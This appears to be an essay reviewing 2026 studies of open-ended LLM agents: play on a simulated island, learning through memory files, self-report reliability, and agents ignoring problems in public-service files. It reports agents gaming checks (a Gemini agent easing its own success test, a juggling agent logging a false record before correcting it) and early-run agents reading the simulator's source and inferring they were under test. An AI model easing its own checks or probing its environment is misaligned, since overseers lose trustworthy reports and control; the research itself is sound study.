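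Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four signs of play. The agents made up unnecessary rules, returned to old activities with variations, used objects in make-believe, and pursued goals for their own sake while readily changing them. For example, after one agent accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart from cubes as a memorial. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed it. Unlike some robots that play to build skills, these agents had no scoring rule for choosing tasks.

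### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of thirteen fresh agents. The two groups used the same model and differed only in what their memory files contained.

| One-hour task | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Objects placed on the Spire, on average | 10.3 | 3.5 |
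| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Height of the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

If the files made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Fresh agents also had to spend part of their hour learning how the commands work, so the comparison measures the value of any experience on the island. Testing whether free play teaches more than assigned practice would require a third group that spent its 30 hours on set exercises.

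A second experiment tested whether particular notes mattered. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. The researchers had hidden this mechanism for the agents to find, and almost all of them did. When the researchers deleted every mention of it from one agent's files, the agent built two towers on average instead of six. Its scores on the other tasks stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the agent's skill depended on its notes, although the researchers tested only three hand-picked agents this way.

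Six agents discovered a technique that the researchers didn't know their simulator allowed. One of them had found that a block thrown from a standing position rose to 19.55. When it threw a block mid-jump, the block reached 32.24, about 6 higher than it had predicted. The agent proposed that the block inherits the body's upward speed. If so, a block thrown while the agent was falling should not rise as high as one thrown from a standing position. The agent tried this, and the block reached only 16.27.

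The simulator's code confirms the explanation:

block's velocity = velocity of the throw + upward boost of 6 + 0.35 × body's velocity

For instance, the block gains an extra 3.5 m/s if the body is rising at 10 m/s, and loses 3.5 m/s if it is falling at that speed. The coding agent Codex added this last term, which the researchers hadn't asked for, when it wrote the island's program from their description.

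This discovery is relevant to the sceptic's claim that models only retrieve what people have written. The agent presumably knew from training that a thrown object picks up the thrower's speed, but it could not have known that this island worked that way, so it had to test it. The technique was also useful. After the researchers deleted it from another run of the same agent, the time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

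The agents also recorded false conclusions. One concluded that jumping lifted it by only about 2 cm, marked this as verified, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a raised platform, either during its 30 hours or in the later tests, though the other twelve agents recorded a way to jump onto them. Its memory file included an instruction to correct any belief that proved false, but this belief made it less likely to try the jumps that would have disproved it. A learner that chose some activities at random would probably have tried jumping again.

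Another agent believed that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them. Its towers became significantly taller when the researchers deleted this belief. Agents can sometimes correct such errors themselves. The agent that went bowling had recorded as a fact that the rock couldn't be placed, but later tried again at a greater height and succeeded.

### An agent that cancelled its own record

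One agent revised its own success test. Its notes listed juggling two blocks as an unsolved challenge, so in hour 22 of its run it wrote a program to throw and catch them in turn. After the program reported ten successful cycles, the agent recorded the achievement in its memory and built a "Juggler's Monument". It then tried for fifty cycles, and the program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds.

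The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a block takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so fifty real cycles would take over two minutes. After the first cycle, the program had been picking up each block within about 80 milliseconds of throwing it, before it could fly. The agent concluded that most of the earlier ten cycles were probably false too.

The agent cancelled the record and added a delay between cycles so that a catch would count only after the block had flown. It missed a block in the second cycle with a delay of 1.4 seconds, but completed ten cycles in 30.7 seconds with a delay of 2.4 seconds. It also added a correction to its diary and rewrote the instructions in its knowledge file.

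In this episode, the agent made nearly all the decisions that people usually make for a machine. It chose the goal, wrote the test, and found and fixed the test's fault, though nobody would have objected if it had kept the easier record. The Gemini agent that failed to predict its own behaviour made its test easier instead.

The stricter rule is clearly a correction because the agent could judge it against the original aim. Juggling requires objects to go up and come down, and the first program didn't check for that. The agent improved its test without changing its aim. The researchers chose this episode as a striking example, so it is little help in estimating how often agents correct themselves this way. The elapsed time also gave the agent an unusually clear clue, and before the correction it had accepted a false result and built a monument to it.

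### What people supplied

The agents chose their own activities, but people supplied much of what kept them active. A file called SOUL.md described the agent as a being born in its world and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." An agent that then explores an island is arguably following instructions.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter general instruction. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is decent evidence that the description wasn't the main cause, though there were only five runs and the comparison didn't cover how much time the agents spent on each activity.

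These five agents still had the memory files, including the knowledge file, which contained advice to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. The runs therefore can't show whether the agents would have experimented so carefully without that advice.

The automatic prompts also remained. The model often ended its turn, and each time the program sent the message, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Despite these prompts, agents without hourly resets became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The 30 hours on the island were thirty separate one-hour sessions, linked by the agent's files.

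The researchers also limited the agents' choices. In early runs, some agents read the island's source code, found other agents' runs, or worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The researchers then isolated each agent from everything but the island and its own files. The agents chose basketball and butterflies after those other options were gone.

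Other instructions may make agents less active. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents in an online chat. Their default prompt called each one a personal assistant with "no independent goals", and at first they mostly reacted to messages from people and one another. After the designers changed the setup, the agents came to send mostly spontaneous messages. The agents could earn almost nothing, so the designers also gave them a basic income of $15 a day to keep them running.

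The choice of model seems to matter more than the description of a curious character. Cloos and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, using the full instructions. A language model then read each run's records and counted the episodes with at least one sign of play.

| Model | Runs | Play episodes | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22 |
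| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and these agents spent more of their time resting or editing their files. None of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. So Opus explored widely without the description, while GPT-5.5 explored much less even with it. The difference may come from the companies' training methods or from the software, because each model ran in a different coding assistant.

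The counts depend on what the language model judged to be play. Claude models did much of the other classification too. Opus 4.7 labelled the activities of agents that ran on Opus 4.7. Opus 5 compared three Claude models for signs of play and gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of the small model Haiku 4.5. The researchers removed the models' names and told Opus 5 to count only actions with a visible result on the island, but a model might still favour behaviour that resembles its own.

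Szeider's experiment gives some reason for caution. Six models rated the same records for signs of conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 10, and a single record could receive anything from 1 to 9. Judges may agree more often about play because it is easier to observe than experience. The task results on the island are more reliable because they come from counting blocks and measuring time.

### Whether the goals are the agents' own

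People didn't choose most of these goals for the agents. For example, nobody asked for a juggling record or decided that a catch should count only after a real flight. In the runs without SOUL.md, nobody had even described the agent as someone who likes to explore. This makes it hard to defend the narrower version of Lovelace's objection, that a person had already stated each aim.

A defender of the objection could say that people stated these aims in the training text. Human writing often mentions towers, bowling and monuments, and the exercises that Nachkov's agent chose seem to come directly from such text. Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples can't fully explain their results, because the agents learned things about a new world that helped them later. But this reply doesn't explain where the agents' aims came from. An agent could get the idea of bowling from human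 writing and still have to learn how the rock rolls.

People also get the idea of bowling from other people, and we still consider the goal their own when they go bowling. It matters more whether something in the agent sustains the goal. On Jaeger's account nothing could, because the agent doesn't make itself. Even without the requirement that an agent make itself, these agents had little at stake, because the island returned to its original state every hour and a failure had almost no consequences for them.

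Some goals lasted, however. One agent's first attempt to reach the top of the Spire fell 3.3 m short. Over five hours it tried standing on a block, building a stack, and finally climbing on the rock, and it sometimes left the problem and came back with a new method. It makes sense to call reaching the top this agent's goal, since that explains why it kept trying new ways to get there.

A final goal behind such projects is much harder to identify. The agent might have been pursuing novelty, complying with the prompts to continue, or acting as a curious character in a story would. All three would look much the same on the island. The model often tried to end its turn, which suggests that it kept going in large part because of the prompts, since an agent with a strong drive to explore would presumably need fewer reminders.

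The agents' own statements can't settle this either, even though they often wrote that they wanted to do something or were excited by a result. Szeider's lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026) describes a test of how far such statements can be trusted. Agents had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt with a new requirement, and they rated how unpleasant this was from 1 to 7. Using a tool that claimed to restore their equilibrium lowered the rating by 1.17 points on average, although the tool only returned a reassuring message and the task was still impossible. A neutral status message had little effect. The ratings therefore depended on the wording of the message rather than the state of the task.

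### Problems that agents name but leave alone

Nothing on the island needed doing, so the agents' projects don't show that they can notice a need and act on it. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested this more directly by giving ten models access to the files of four simulated public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained problems that the team had the authority to deal with, including pending reviews and gaps in the records. The agents received prompts such as "Do what you want" and could read files, write new ones or run code.

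The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a file or gave themselves a task in only 18.7%. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something, although the agents read the records in only half of them.

The researchers also tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The table compares this prompt with the open prompts for the nine models they tested with both.

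| Share of runs in which the agent | Open prompts | Prompt to see what needs doing |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one of the problems | 72% | 59% |
| Worked on one | 4.3% | 3.1% |

These models could clearly notice a problem without adopting it as a goal. Most of them were small or old, and a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did far more. Tested only with the second prompt, it worked on a problem in 87% of its runs. But it also made more errors that someone would have to catch, writing a file that contradicted the records in 35% of runs.

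Doing nothing may sometimes have been the right decision. A person who found an unfinished staffing plan might prefer to ask before changing it. In about a third of the runs with open prompts, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to message anyone.

Agents given a task have also adopted instrumental goals nobody requested, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents.

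Kozachek and Srivastava's university used their test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. The university rejected Apertus-8B, which produced something in 90% of its runs, because much of the output was boilerplate. It chose Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of the model's files contradicted the records. Without a task, Mistral Small usually writes little and states that it needs an instruction.
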